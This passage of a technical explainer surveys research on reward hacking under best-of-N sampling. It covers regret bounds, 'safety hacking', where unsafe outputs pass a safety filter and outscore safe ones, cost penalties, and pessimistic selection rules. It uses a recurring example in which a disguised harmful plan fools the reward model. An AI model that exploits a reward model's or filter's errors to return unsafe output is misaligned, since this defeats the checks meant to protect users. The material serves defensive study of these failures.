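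They also state a theorem that, as N grows, true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose outputs are good if their scores fall between the top 30% and the top 1%, or within the top 0.001%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 29% of the time at N = 1, 78% at N = 5, 1% at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 1,000,000, so true reward changes direction twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once. A developer who doesn't know the shape of r(u) cannot safely infer from a few values of N what will happen at much larger ones.

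### How large the loss can get

Huang and colleagues bound the loss without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They compare best-of-N with a *comparator*, a hypothetical policy π* that answers the prompt well. The loss, called regret, is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-N. Their bound depends on the reward model's accuracy and on how often the base policy produces the comparator's outputs.

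They measure accuracy by the average squared error on the base policy's own outputs,

ε² = E over y from π_ref of (r(x, y) − r*(x, y))²,

where r is the reward model's score and r* is the true reward. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = E over y from π* of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

C is how many times likelier the comparator is than the base policy to produce an output, averaged over the comparator's outputs. A high C means the base policy covers those outputs poorly. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If the comparator always returns one output that the base policy produces 10% of the time, C is 10.

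For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

C/N + √N × ε.

C/N bounds the loss from not drawing a good enough output. N draws from the base policy can replace one draw from the comparator if the comparator is at most about N times as likely as the base policy to produce the output. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction C/N of the comparator's outputs exceed that ratio, and missing one lowers the reward by at most its full range.

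The loss from overrated outputs is at most √N × ε. Since ε² is the average squared error over the base policy's outputs, rare outputs can have very large errors. If outputs with a total probability of 1/N have scores that are too high by √N × ε, they contribute (1/N) × Nε² = ε², which is the entire average. N draws include at least one of these outputs about 63% of the time, and best-of-N can select it because of its inflated score.

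With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound behaves as follows:

| N | C/N | √N × ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

At N = 10,000 the base policy has almost certainly produced a good output, but the possible loss from overrating equals the full reward range. Setting the two quantities equal gives a best N of about (C/ε)^(2/3), which here is 100, and a regret of about (C × ε²)^(1/3). A reward model with a tenth of the error, ε = 0.001, would raise the best N to about 460 and lower each quantity from 0.1 to about 0.02.

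Huang and colleagues also prove that losses of this size can occur by constructing, for any N, a case where C is small and the regret is still about √N × ε. They also show that every N has a case with small C and a regret of at least about ε^(2/3), which matches the bound at the best N. Knowing C and ε is therefore not enough to choose an N that always gives lower regret.

These cases require errors that grow very quickly as outputs become rarer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that when extreme rewards are less common than this, the reward under best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N. It concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failures that the same rewards can cause in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

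No selection method can guarantee a regret below about √C × ε (0.03 in the example), however many outputs it samples. Suppose the comparator's outputs make up 1/C of the base policy's outputs. The reward model could misjudge all of them by √C × ε without exceeding its average error. The scores could be the same whether those outputs were better or worse than the rest, so no rule based on the scores could tell which. (The formal result has a factor of 1/4 and assumes that C is at least 16, so 0.03 is a rough figure.) Best-of-N can have higher regret than this limit because it must draw many more than C outputs to be sure of finding good ones, which exposes it to rarer outputs with larger errors. Huang and colleagues reach the limit with a more cautious selection rule.

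### When outputs are simply safe or unsafe

The guarantee for best-of-N is better if the true reward is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one. A natural comparator is the base policy restricted to its safe outputs. If a share p of outputs are safe, this comparator is exactly 1/p times likelier than the base policy to produce each safe output, so C = 1/p. No safe output is any harder to find than that ratio implies, and C/N can be replaced with something much smaller:

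e^(−pN) + √N × ε.

The first part is close to (1 − p)^N, the probability that N draws include no safe output. This probability shrinks so quickly that N can stay much lower. At p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the best N is about ln(1/ε)/p = 46, which makes the probability about 1% and √N × ε equal to 0.07. The general limit is 0.03, and the gap comes only from the logarithm. A well-tuned best-of-N is therefore close to the best possible method for this kind of safety.

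An error of 0.01 is very small, however. If the reward model also gives only scores of 0 and 1, ε² is the share of outputs it misjudges, so ε = 0.01 means one mistake in 10,000 outputs. The filter from the previous section accepted 95% of safe outputs and 5% of unsafe ones, so it misjudges 5% of outputs and has ε = 0.22. At p = 0.1, √C × ε is then 0.71, more than twice the actual share of accepted outputs that are unsafe, which is 32%. The bounds are much more useful for understanding how the risk changes with N than for predicting its size.

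Attacked prompts are harder in this theory too. If an attack lowers p from 10% to 0.1% and ε stays at 0.01, C rises from 10 to 1,000 and the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.32. The best N also rises, from 46 to about 4,600, so no single N suits both the original prompt and the attacked one. A developer usually knows neither p nor ε for a given prompt.

### Accuracy at 8,192 samples

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N with small, older open models on questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 512 harder problems from MATH. For each question they generated about 20,000 answers, then repeatedly drew random subsets to estimate the accuracy at each N. They used four reward models: OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ArmoRM (8 billion).

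The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single draw to best-of-N with N = 8,192. A change of +100% means accuracy doubled.

| Task and base policy | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
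| MATH, Phi-3-Mini | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| MATH, Phi-3-Small | −4.9% | +5.3% | +20.0% | +8.4% |
| MATH, Mistral-7B | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

With OASST as the reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 samples gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than drawing a single sample, for all four base policies. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising. On MATH, only Mistral-7B's decline was clearly larger than the statistical noise. Results on college mathematics and chemistry questions were even noisier.

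The stronger reward models nearly always gave large gains even at 8,192 samples, and some of their curves never turned down. Huang and colleagues looked at the scores for one GSM8K question to see why. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer and lower scores to all the wrong ones, so with a large enough N, best-of-N would always pick a right answer. A developer can't assume that reward hacking will appear at some practical N, or that a reward model is safe to use with many samples because it worked well on another task.

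The table uses the same very large N throughout, so these results do not show that best-of-N performs poorly when N is well chosen. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a tuned N performed about as well as their more cautious rule, which they expected because the answers were simply right or wrong. The experiments also measured correctness, and a safety reward model could make different errors among the outputs it scores highest.

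### Is a well-tuned best-of-N optimal?

For rewards with more than two values, the answer depends on the measure of success. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average true reward is often the wrong measure. Developers mostly train reward models on pairs of answers and judge chat models by which answer people prefer, so there may be no meaningful numerical reward behind those preferences. Squared error has a related flaw, because doubling every score changes ε but never changes which output best-of-N returns.

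They use the *win rate* instead, which is the probability that the selected output is better than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model by its *pairwise error* ε_pw, which is how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two random outputs is better. Leaving out logarithms, the shortfall in win rate compared with the comparator is at most about

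N × ε_pw + E_N,

where E_N is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds N times the base policy's. They also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall than this formula gives at the best N, apart from a logarithmic factor. By this standard, a well-tuned best-of-N is essentially optimal.

Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, because N × ε_pw keeps growing. E_N is at most C/N, so if C = 10 and the reward model misorders one pair in 10,000, the best N is about 320, where C/N and N × ε_pw are each about 0.03. At N = 10,000, N × ε_pw reaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything. If the reward model misorders one pair in 10, this happens at N = 10.

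The two papers' results are compatible. To show that best-of-N falls short, Huang and colleagues use cases in which outputs that are rare under the base policy greatly affect the average reward but barely affect the win rate. Conversely, Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average true reward.

If every output is either safe or unsafe, the dispute hardly matters. Raising the probability of a safe output by 10 percentage points raises the win rate by exactly 5 percentage points, so both measures rank methods in the same order. A well-tuned best-of-N does well on both.

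The choice between win rate and average true reward matters a great deal if some failures are much worse than others. The win rate counts a usable plan for a bomb as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly less clear than its rival. In the opening example, the reward model overrates only the disguised plan, which is one output in 1,000. If there are no ties among the other outputs, the win rate is highest at N = 31, where it reaches 94%, compared with 50% for a single draw. But best-of-N then returns the disguised plan 3% of the time, about 30 times as often as the base policy does. A developer who tuned N by win rate would see a large improvement, even though average true reward would have fallen if the penalty for dangerous outputs were large enough.

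## Filtering for safety and then ranking by reward

A reward model that overrates dangerous answers does no harm if a safety filter removes those answers first, so developers often combine the two. The system draws N outputs, discards those the filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one left. *LaMDA* (2022) describes an early example, a Google chatbot that dropped replies with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to be.

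Wachi and colleagues call this method constrained best-of-N. It fails when it returns an unsafe output that passed the filter, a failure they call *safety hacking*. In the fireworks example, the filter might reject the plain wiring plan and accept the kit answer, the refusal and the disguised plan. The user then gets whichever of the three the reward model scores highest, which may well be the disguised plan because it is long and detailed.

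### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking can become more likely as N grows if the filter accepts some unsafe outputs and the reward model favours them. Wachi and colleagues call the first error *contamination*. Its amount is the unsafe share of accepted outputs, or 1 minus the precision ceiling. The second error, *amplification*, makes the system return unsafe outputs more often than a random choice among accepted outputs would, and it can grow with N while contamination stays the same.

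Suppose 1% of the base policy's outputs are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe output. The chance that best-of-N returns one of them is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

Usually the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap. To cover that case, Wachi and colleagues take any score t and define two probabilities for a single draw:

- Ψ_A(t) is the probability that the output is safe, passes the filter and scores above t;
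- Ψ_B(t) is the probability that the output is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t.

If the N draws include an accepted unsafe output above t and no accepted safe output above t, the system has to return an unsafe output. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

The first part is the chance that no accepted safe output scores above t. The second part removes the cases where no accepted output of either kind does. Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe outputs gives a chance that the system has to return a safe one, and subtracting this from 1 gives an upper bound:

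1 − (1 − Ψ_B(t))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

Both bounds hold for every t, so we can choose the t that makes each one tightest. They depend mainly on N × Ψ_A(t) and N × Ψ_B(t), the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted outputs above t. Safety hacking is likely if, for some t, the draws probably include several unsafe accepted outputs above t but no safe ones.

As in ordinary best-of-N, the upper tails of the score distributions determine the result when N is large. If unsafe outputs have the heavier upper tail, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows, however few of them the filter accepts. This happens, for example, when true rewards have a limited range and the reward model's errors are roughly normal in the upper tail, with a wider spread for unsafe outputs than for safe ones.

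The proofs assume that the system draws outputs independently and filters them once. They do not cover tree search, where earlier scores influence what the model generates next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that such a search could amplify the filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A filter and a reward model can both be very accurate on average and still produce safety hacking almost every time. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a base policy that has only two outputs, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe output has a small probability q (ε in their paper). The filter gives the safe output a perfect score of 1 and the unsafe output a score of exactly b, so both pass. The true reward of both outputs is 0, but the reward model gives the unsafe one a slightly higher score, ξ.

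The root-mean-square error is b√q for the filter and ξ√q for the reward model, so both errors vanish as q approaches zero. But the system still returns the unsafe output whenever it draws it, with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. To make this probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

N = ln(1/δ) / q

outputs, which is a constant divided by q.

With q = 0.0001, b = 0.95 and ξ = 0.01, the filter's error is 0.0095 and the reward model's error is 0.0001. The system returns the unsafe output 63% of the time at N = 10,000 and 99% at about N = 46,000. Making ξ smaller does not help, because any reward advantage, however small, is enough for the unsafe output to be selected.

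Few systems would draw 10,000 outputs for one request, and this is a worst case in which the unsafe output always wins. But in this case, even a small N adds risk. While N × q is small, the risk is about N times that of a single draw, so 20 draws make an unsafe answer nearly 20 times as likely. Reducing the filter's error tenfold in this example lowers q by a factor of 100, so the system can draw 100 times as many outputs at the same risk.

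### A simulation with known safety

Wachi and colleagues tested the theory in the simulation where 39% of candidates were both safe and accepted and 1% were unsafe but accepted. The safe candidates had a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's scores had normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

With constrained best-of-N, the share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 0.023 at N = 1 to 0.9996 at N = 8,192. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, which is the reward of an unsafe output.

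The lower bound explains most of this. At t = 1.75, 8,192 draws include on average 0.003 accepted safe outputs and 5 accepted unsafe outputs above t, so by the bound, the probability of safety hacking is at least about 99%.

The result depends heavily on the spread of the reward errors. When the errors for safe and unsafe candidates both had a standard deviation of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. When the standard deviation for unsafe candidates was 0.6, safety hacking reached 70% at N = 8,192. The filter accepted 1% of unsafe candidates in both cases, so the safe system could not have been identified from the filter's error rate alone.

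### Harmful prompts and a real filter

The language-model experiment used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Wachi and colleagues generated 256 responses to each prompt with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses for safety, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. The HarmBench classifier then classified the top-ranked response as safe or unsafe. To estimate the results for smaller N, the researchers shuffled each set of 256 responses 100 times and used the first N each time.

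The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. When the researchers replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, the share fell to 6.8%. The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from the ranking.

An unsafe response can win in two ways. Either no safe candidate passed the filter, or at least one did but an unsafe candidate outscored them all. The researchers measured the two separately (the figures do not add up exactly because of rounding):

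| Share of returned responses | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, with no safe candidate available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe, and outscored every safe candidate | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe responses | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more samples nearly always produced a safe candidate. With Beaver, however, the system often passed over it.

A third filter test gave a similar but weaker result. It used Google's ShieldGemma instead of Llama Guard as the filter, and Beaver as the reward model. The unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. At N = 256, when both safe and unsafe candidates had passed the filter, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time. The published figures imply that both kinds passed in only about 39% of cases. In most of the others, every accepted candidate was safe.

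An average over prompts can hide large differences in risk between them. Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe outputs have the heavier tail on a given share of prompts, the average rate of safety hacking eventually reaches at least that share as N grows. A rate that levels off at 10% could mean that the system fails almost every time on a tenth of the prompts. The experiment does not show what happens far beyond 256 samples, so Skywork's good result may not hold for much larger N.

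The percentages also leave out prompts where the filter rejected every response. Llama Guard accepted about 83% of responses to a separate set of validation prompts. If it accepted a similar share of the test responses, a system that refuses when nothing passes would have given an unsafe answer to roughly 7.5% of all test prompts at N = 1. At N = 256, that figure would rise to about 13% with Beaver and fall only slightly with Skywork, to at most 6.8%.

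### How far to trust the labels

These results rely on the HarmBench classifier to judge which responses are safe, and it makes mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared it with the majority verdict of human raters on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but only 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. These figures and its overall accuracy of 90.1% imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses.

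A false alarm rate that high would account for all of the 9.1% that Wachi and colleagues measured at N = 1. The false alarm rate in their experiment was probably lower, since plain refusals are easy to judge, but some of the apparent safety hacking may be harmless.

Using the same labels for both reward models makes the comparison fairer, but the classifier's errors could still bias it. For example, Beaver might prefer detailed answers that the classifier is especially likely to flag by mistake. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its own automated judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. It treats the resulting rates of unsafe responses as imprecise and warns that the errors may not cancel out when comparing systems.

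Grades from a second judge, GPT-5 mini, support the main finding. Wachi and colleagues had it grade responses from 0 for anything unsafe or useless to 1 for safe answers that fully met a legitimate request. With Beaver, these grades fell as N grew, while Beaver's scores rose.

### Why the reward models differed

Beaver's training data help explain its poor result. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), human annotators ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the reward model learned only from the helpfulness rankings. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer counts as more helpful than a refusal, even though it is more harmful.

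Dai and colleagues paired the Beaver reward model with a separate *cost model* trained to score harm. Ranking answers to harmful prompts with Beaver alone therefore removes a safeguard they intended. The result with Beaver is evidence about ranking by helpfulness, and other reward models may do much better.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the version of the reward model used here scored 96.7% on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Yet an unsafe response outscored every safe one in 5.3% of cases at N = 256. A test with a few candidates per prompt provides little evidence about which responses will score highest among 256.

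Ranking by harmlessness alone would cause a different problem by misranking responses to prompts that deserve an answer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on data about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Models trained only on harmlessness ranked the right answer first for 98.7% of test prompts that deserved a refusal, but for only 5.8% of prompts that deserved an answer. Training on both goals did not fully solve this. On safety tasks, the combined models got right only 62% of the cases that at least one single-purpose model got right. These reward models were far smaller than Skywork, so the effect may not be the same size for Skywork.

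### Adding a penalty for harm

After filtering, the ranking ignores how narrowly an output passed. A penalty can use that information. If c is a learned cost that is higher for more harmful outputs, the system can return the output with the highest value of

r − λc,

where λ is the weight on harm. Suppose the four fireworks answers have the following scores, and a filter would reject any output with a cost above 0:

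| Output | Reward r | Cost c | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kit answer | 2 | −3 | 5 | **8** | 17 |
| Refusal | −2 | −4 | 2 | 6 | **18** |
| Wiring plan | 6 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −14 |
| Disguised plan | 5 | −1 | **6** | 7 | 10 |

Filtering and then ranking by reward returns the disguised plan, as does a weight of 1 on the cost. A weight of 2 returns the kit answer, because the cost model rates the disguised plan as somewhat less safe than the kit answer. A weight of 5 returns the refusal. If the cost model gave the disguised plan and the kit answer the same cost, no weight would rank the kit answer first. An output with an overrated reward or an underrated cost can still be selected, so drawing more samples can cause the same kind of reward hacking as in ordinary best-of-N.

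*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, by Chittepu and colleagues, chooses the weight λ to meet a limit on the average cost. The theory is based on an idealised policy that multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by a factor proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), where β controls how far the new policy can move from the base policy. The average cost of this idealised policy never rises as λ grows, so a simple search can find the smallest weight that meets the limit. The researchers estimated a range for the weight from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, then chose a value near the top of that range in case the prompts in actual use were different.

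For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with N = 20, the average cost without a penalty was −3.5. Meeting a limit of −4 required a penalty weight of 0.6, and meeting a limit of −4.5 required a weight of 17.4. No weight could bring the average down to −5, because the penalty only affects which of the base policy's candidates is selected. The required weight also depends on the number of samples. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the penalty becomes too strong when fewer samples are used than in calibration.

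A set of answers can meet the limit on average and still include an unsafe one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, so they would meet a limit of −4. The limit also applies to the learned cost, which may be wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that an earlier cost model reacted to words such as "lock picking" and "dangerous" even in harmless answers, and rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. They attribute part of the problem to training on pairs, which can raise the cost of a safe answer because the other answer in the pair was safer.

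Chittepu and colleagues evaluated their method with two kinds of judge, and the measured effect of the penalty depended on the judge. In the scores from the Beaver project's learned reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated penalty weight had the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that left the base policy unchanged. In the scores from GPT-4o mini, helpfulness and safety hardly changed whether the weight was zero, 0.6 or 2.

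The researchers argue that GPT-4o mini rated helpfulness and safety as a single quality, since its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That may be right, but the learned judges and the models used for selection were both trained on similar human rankings, so they may share errors that make the penalty look more effective than it is.

Some designs multiply scores instead. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that picked the best of eight replies. Sparrow scored each reply by multiplying a preference score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities that the reply followed each rule.

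This geometric mean can make one serious violation look minor. If a reply is certain to follow 17 of 18 rules but has a 1% chance of following the other, its geometric mean is 0.77. It would outscore an average reply that follows every rule if people preferred it just 65% of the time. Using the lowest of the 18 probabilities instead of the mean would multiply the reply's preference score by 0.01.

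## Selection rules that do not degrade as N grows

In best-of-N, N controls both how many outputs the system samples and how strongly it favors outputs with high reward-model scores. Keeping the best of N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is under the base policy.

Several newer rules limit how far selection can move from the base policy, using a setting separate from N. With that setting fixed, drawing more outputs only brings the output probabilities closer to the target distribution. Increasing N therefore does little harm, though the benefit is small beyond a certain point.

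### Pessimism by rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues call their rule InferenceTimePessimism, after a principle from reinforcement learning: where an estimate is uncertain, assume the truth is worse. For scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N outputs from the base policy and score each one.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of relu((r − λ)/β) over the N outputs is exactly 1. Here r is an output's score, relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and β sets how cautious the rule is.
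3. Give each output the weight w = relu((r − λ)/β), which is how many times likelier the rule should make it than the base policy does.
4. Go through a second batch of N outputs, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted. M = (1 − λ)/β is the weight of an output with a perfect score.

If the rule accepts nothing, it returns one more draw from the base policy. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch in step 4 and fell back on best-of-N instead.

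Suppose five outputs sampled for the fireworks prompt receive the scores below. The table gives each output's weight and, in brackets, its chance of selection if the system picks among these five in proportion to weight.

| Output | Score | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised plan | 0.9 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) | 1.75 (35%) |
| Kit answer | 0.8 | 0 | 2 (40%) | 1.5 (30%) |
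| Wiring plan | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 (15%) |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (10%) |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (10%) |

At β = 0.1, the amounts by which scores exceed λ must sum to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If only the top two scores exceed λ, then (0.9 − λ) + (0.8 − λ) = 0.5, so λ = 0.6. The other three scores are below 0.6, as assumed, and the top two get weights of 0.3/0.1 = 3 and 0.2/0.1 = 2. At β = 0.4, the sum must be 2, so λ = 0.2, which is below all five scores.

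With the smallest β, the rule is the same as best-of-five and returns the disguised plan. A larger β makes the rule less likely to return the disguised plan, but it also makes the rule sometimes return the plain wiring plan. The rule can't identify which score is wrong, so it can only reduce the influence of every score.

At β = 0.1, M is (1 − 0.6)/0.1 = 4, so step 4 accepts a disguised plan 75% of the time and a kit answer 50% of the time. With only these five outputs, it would accept none of them 12.5% of the time, so N needs to be several times M. M never exceeds 1 + 1/β, however large N is.

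### What the rule guarantees

Provided N is at least about 1/β, the regret is at most about

√C × ε + β × C + ε²/β,

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's error, as in the bound for best-of-N. The first part is the limit that no selection method can beat. β × C is the possible loss from too much caution, and ε²/β is the possible loss from too much trust in the scores.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three parts equal to √C × ε, and the rule then needs about √C/ε samples. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 316 samples for a regret near 0.03. Best-of-N with the optimal N guarantees a regret near 0.1 with about 100 samples. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show only roughly how much more computation the better guarantee takes.

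Some of that extra computation is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that any method using fewer than about 1/ε samples has regret of at least about 1/N in some cases, even when coverage is good.

The choice of β still matters. In the example, a β ten times too large or ten times too small makes one of the last two parts about 0.3. But once β is fixed, the bound holds for every sufficiently large N, a property that Huang and colleagues call *scaling-monotonic*. Despite the name, performance can still fall as N grows if it starts above the level that the bound guarantees, but it cannot fall below that level.

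### Why a chi-squared penalty works better than a KL penalty

The weights in step 3 come from an optimisation problem. They define the policy π with the highest value of

average score − β × (C_π − 1)/2,

where C_π is the coverage coefficient of π itself, or how many times likelier π is than the base policy to produce an output, averaged over π's own outputs. The quantity (C_π − 1)/2 is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies, as Huang and colleagues define it.

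The reward model's average error on π's outputs is at most √C_π × ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. By limiting C_π, the penalty therefore limits how much the reward model's errors can distort the selection.

The KL divergence, a more common penalty, averages the logarithm of the same ratio. Because logarithms grow slowly, the KL divergence can stay small even when a rare output becomes many thousands of times more likely. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so a rare output with a high score can outweigh all the other outputs.

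Suppose 90% of outputs have a true reward of 0.5, 10% have a true reward of 0.6, and one in a million has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them all correctly except the last kind, which it scores 1. With a KL penalty and β = 0.03, the policy returns the worthless output 82% of the time. With β = 0.1 it almost never does, but it returns a good output only 23% of the time. The best choice of β gives an average true reward of about 0.54. A chi-squared penalty with β = 0.01 gives 0.60, because it returns a good output almost every time and the worthless one about once in 20,000. (Best-of-N with N = 100 also reaches 0.60, so the problem lies in the exponential weights and not in selection by score as such.)

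Huang and colleagues cite their own earlier proof that a KL-penalised policy can miss the best guarantee for every choice of β. They also point out that rejection sampling can need far more draws with the KL penalty than with the chi-squared penalty. The number of draws needed is about the largest factor by which rejection sampling has to raise an output's probability. That factor is about 1/β with the chi-squared penalty and can be about exp(1/β) with the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared penalty needs about 20 draws, while the KL penalty can need about 485 million.

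### Simpler rules

Sriraman and Block propose a rule that is much easier to run. It draws N outputs and returns a random one from the N/M highest-scoring, with N/M rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 100, it picks from the top ten. If N is M or less, the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

Leaving out constants, its shortfall in win rate is at most about

E_M + M × ε_pw + 1/N,

where ε_pw is again the pairwise error. Apart from the 1/N, this is their bound for best-of-N with M in place of N. With C = 10 and one misordered pair in 10,000, the best M is therefore about 320, the same as the best N was. But N can now rise to 10,000, where the rule picks from the top 32 outputs, and the first two parts stay at about 0.03 each.

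The rule limits the damage from an overrated output but does not prevent it. If one output in 1,000 is a disguised plan with the highest score, setting M = 31 keeps the chance of returning it at about 3% for any N above 31. Extra draws also stop helping, because drawing far more than M samples can only remove the 1/N term.

The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold λ and does not change when the reward model is rescaled. Sriraman and Block prove that, by win rate, the chi-squared rule can do worse than theirs by any factor, even at both rules' best settings. This does not mean theirs is better by average true reward. The two authors expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where nobody needs protection from a large N, since M takes as much tuning as N.

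*Soft best-of-N* draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(γ × score). At γ = 0 every output is equally likely to be picked, and as γ grows the method approaches best-of-N. For the five fireworks answers, γ = 10 gives the disguised plan a 71% chance and the kit answer 26%. With many samples, soft best-of-N approximates the KL-penalised policy, so it can also be vulnerable to rare outputs with very high scores.

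Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune, a method for tuning γ. It needs a set of outputs, collected once, with both reward-model scores and true rewards. In practice, the true rewards might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the γ at which percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the outputs the rule would select. At that point, relying slightly more on the scores would no longer raise the average true reward. HedgeTune can also tune N in best-of-N.

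HedgeTune relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point, but the theorem does not hold for every reward. A developer who already has the calibration data can avoid this problem by calculating the average true reward for each setting across the whole range and choosing the setting with the highest average.

In their synthetic test, a higher score meant a lower true reward among the top 5% of outputs. From about N = 50 onwards, soft best-of-N with the best γ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained reward models with 44 million parameters to imitate a larger model that stood in for the true reward. In some of the training data, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen γ reached the highest true reward without the decline at larger N, and so did best-of-N when stopped at the right N. When a reward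 model was wrong throughout, the best γ was 0, which ignores the model. They used the larger model both to choose the settings and to measure the results, so a developer with a less reliable judge should expect a smaller benefit.

On some tasks, a selection rule can exclude rare outputs more directly. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) discard any answer that makes up less than a minimum share of the N samples, then choose the highest-scoring answer that remains. They reason that the reward model was trained on few examples of rare answers and is more likely to misjudge them. On problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of best-of-N tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000, while that of Best-of-Majority did not fall significantly. From N = 200, Best-of-Majority was more accurate than both best-of-N and choosing the most common answer.

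This method works for mathematics because many solutions end in the same answer. Free-form replies rarely repeat, so a safety system would first have to group them by meaning. In the fireworks example, the method would remove a disguised plan that appears once in 1,000 draws, but not one that an attacker has made common.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the reward estimate when an output looks unfamiliar. It can therefore treat two outputs with the same high score differently, which rules based only on scores cannot do. The method assumes that the unfamiliar outputs are the ones the reward model overrates.

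### Pessimism against best-of-N in practice

Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic rule with best-of-N at N = 8,192, and reported the rule's results at its best β. They used the same mathematics and chemistry questions, base policies and reward models as in their tests of best-of-N. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, relative to a single draw, with the weakest of the four reward models (OASST) and one of the strongest (ArmoRM).

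| Base policy | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
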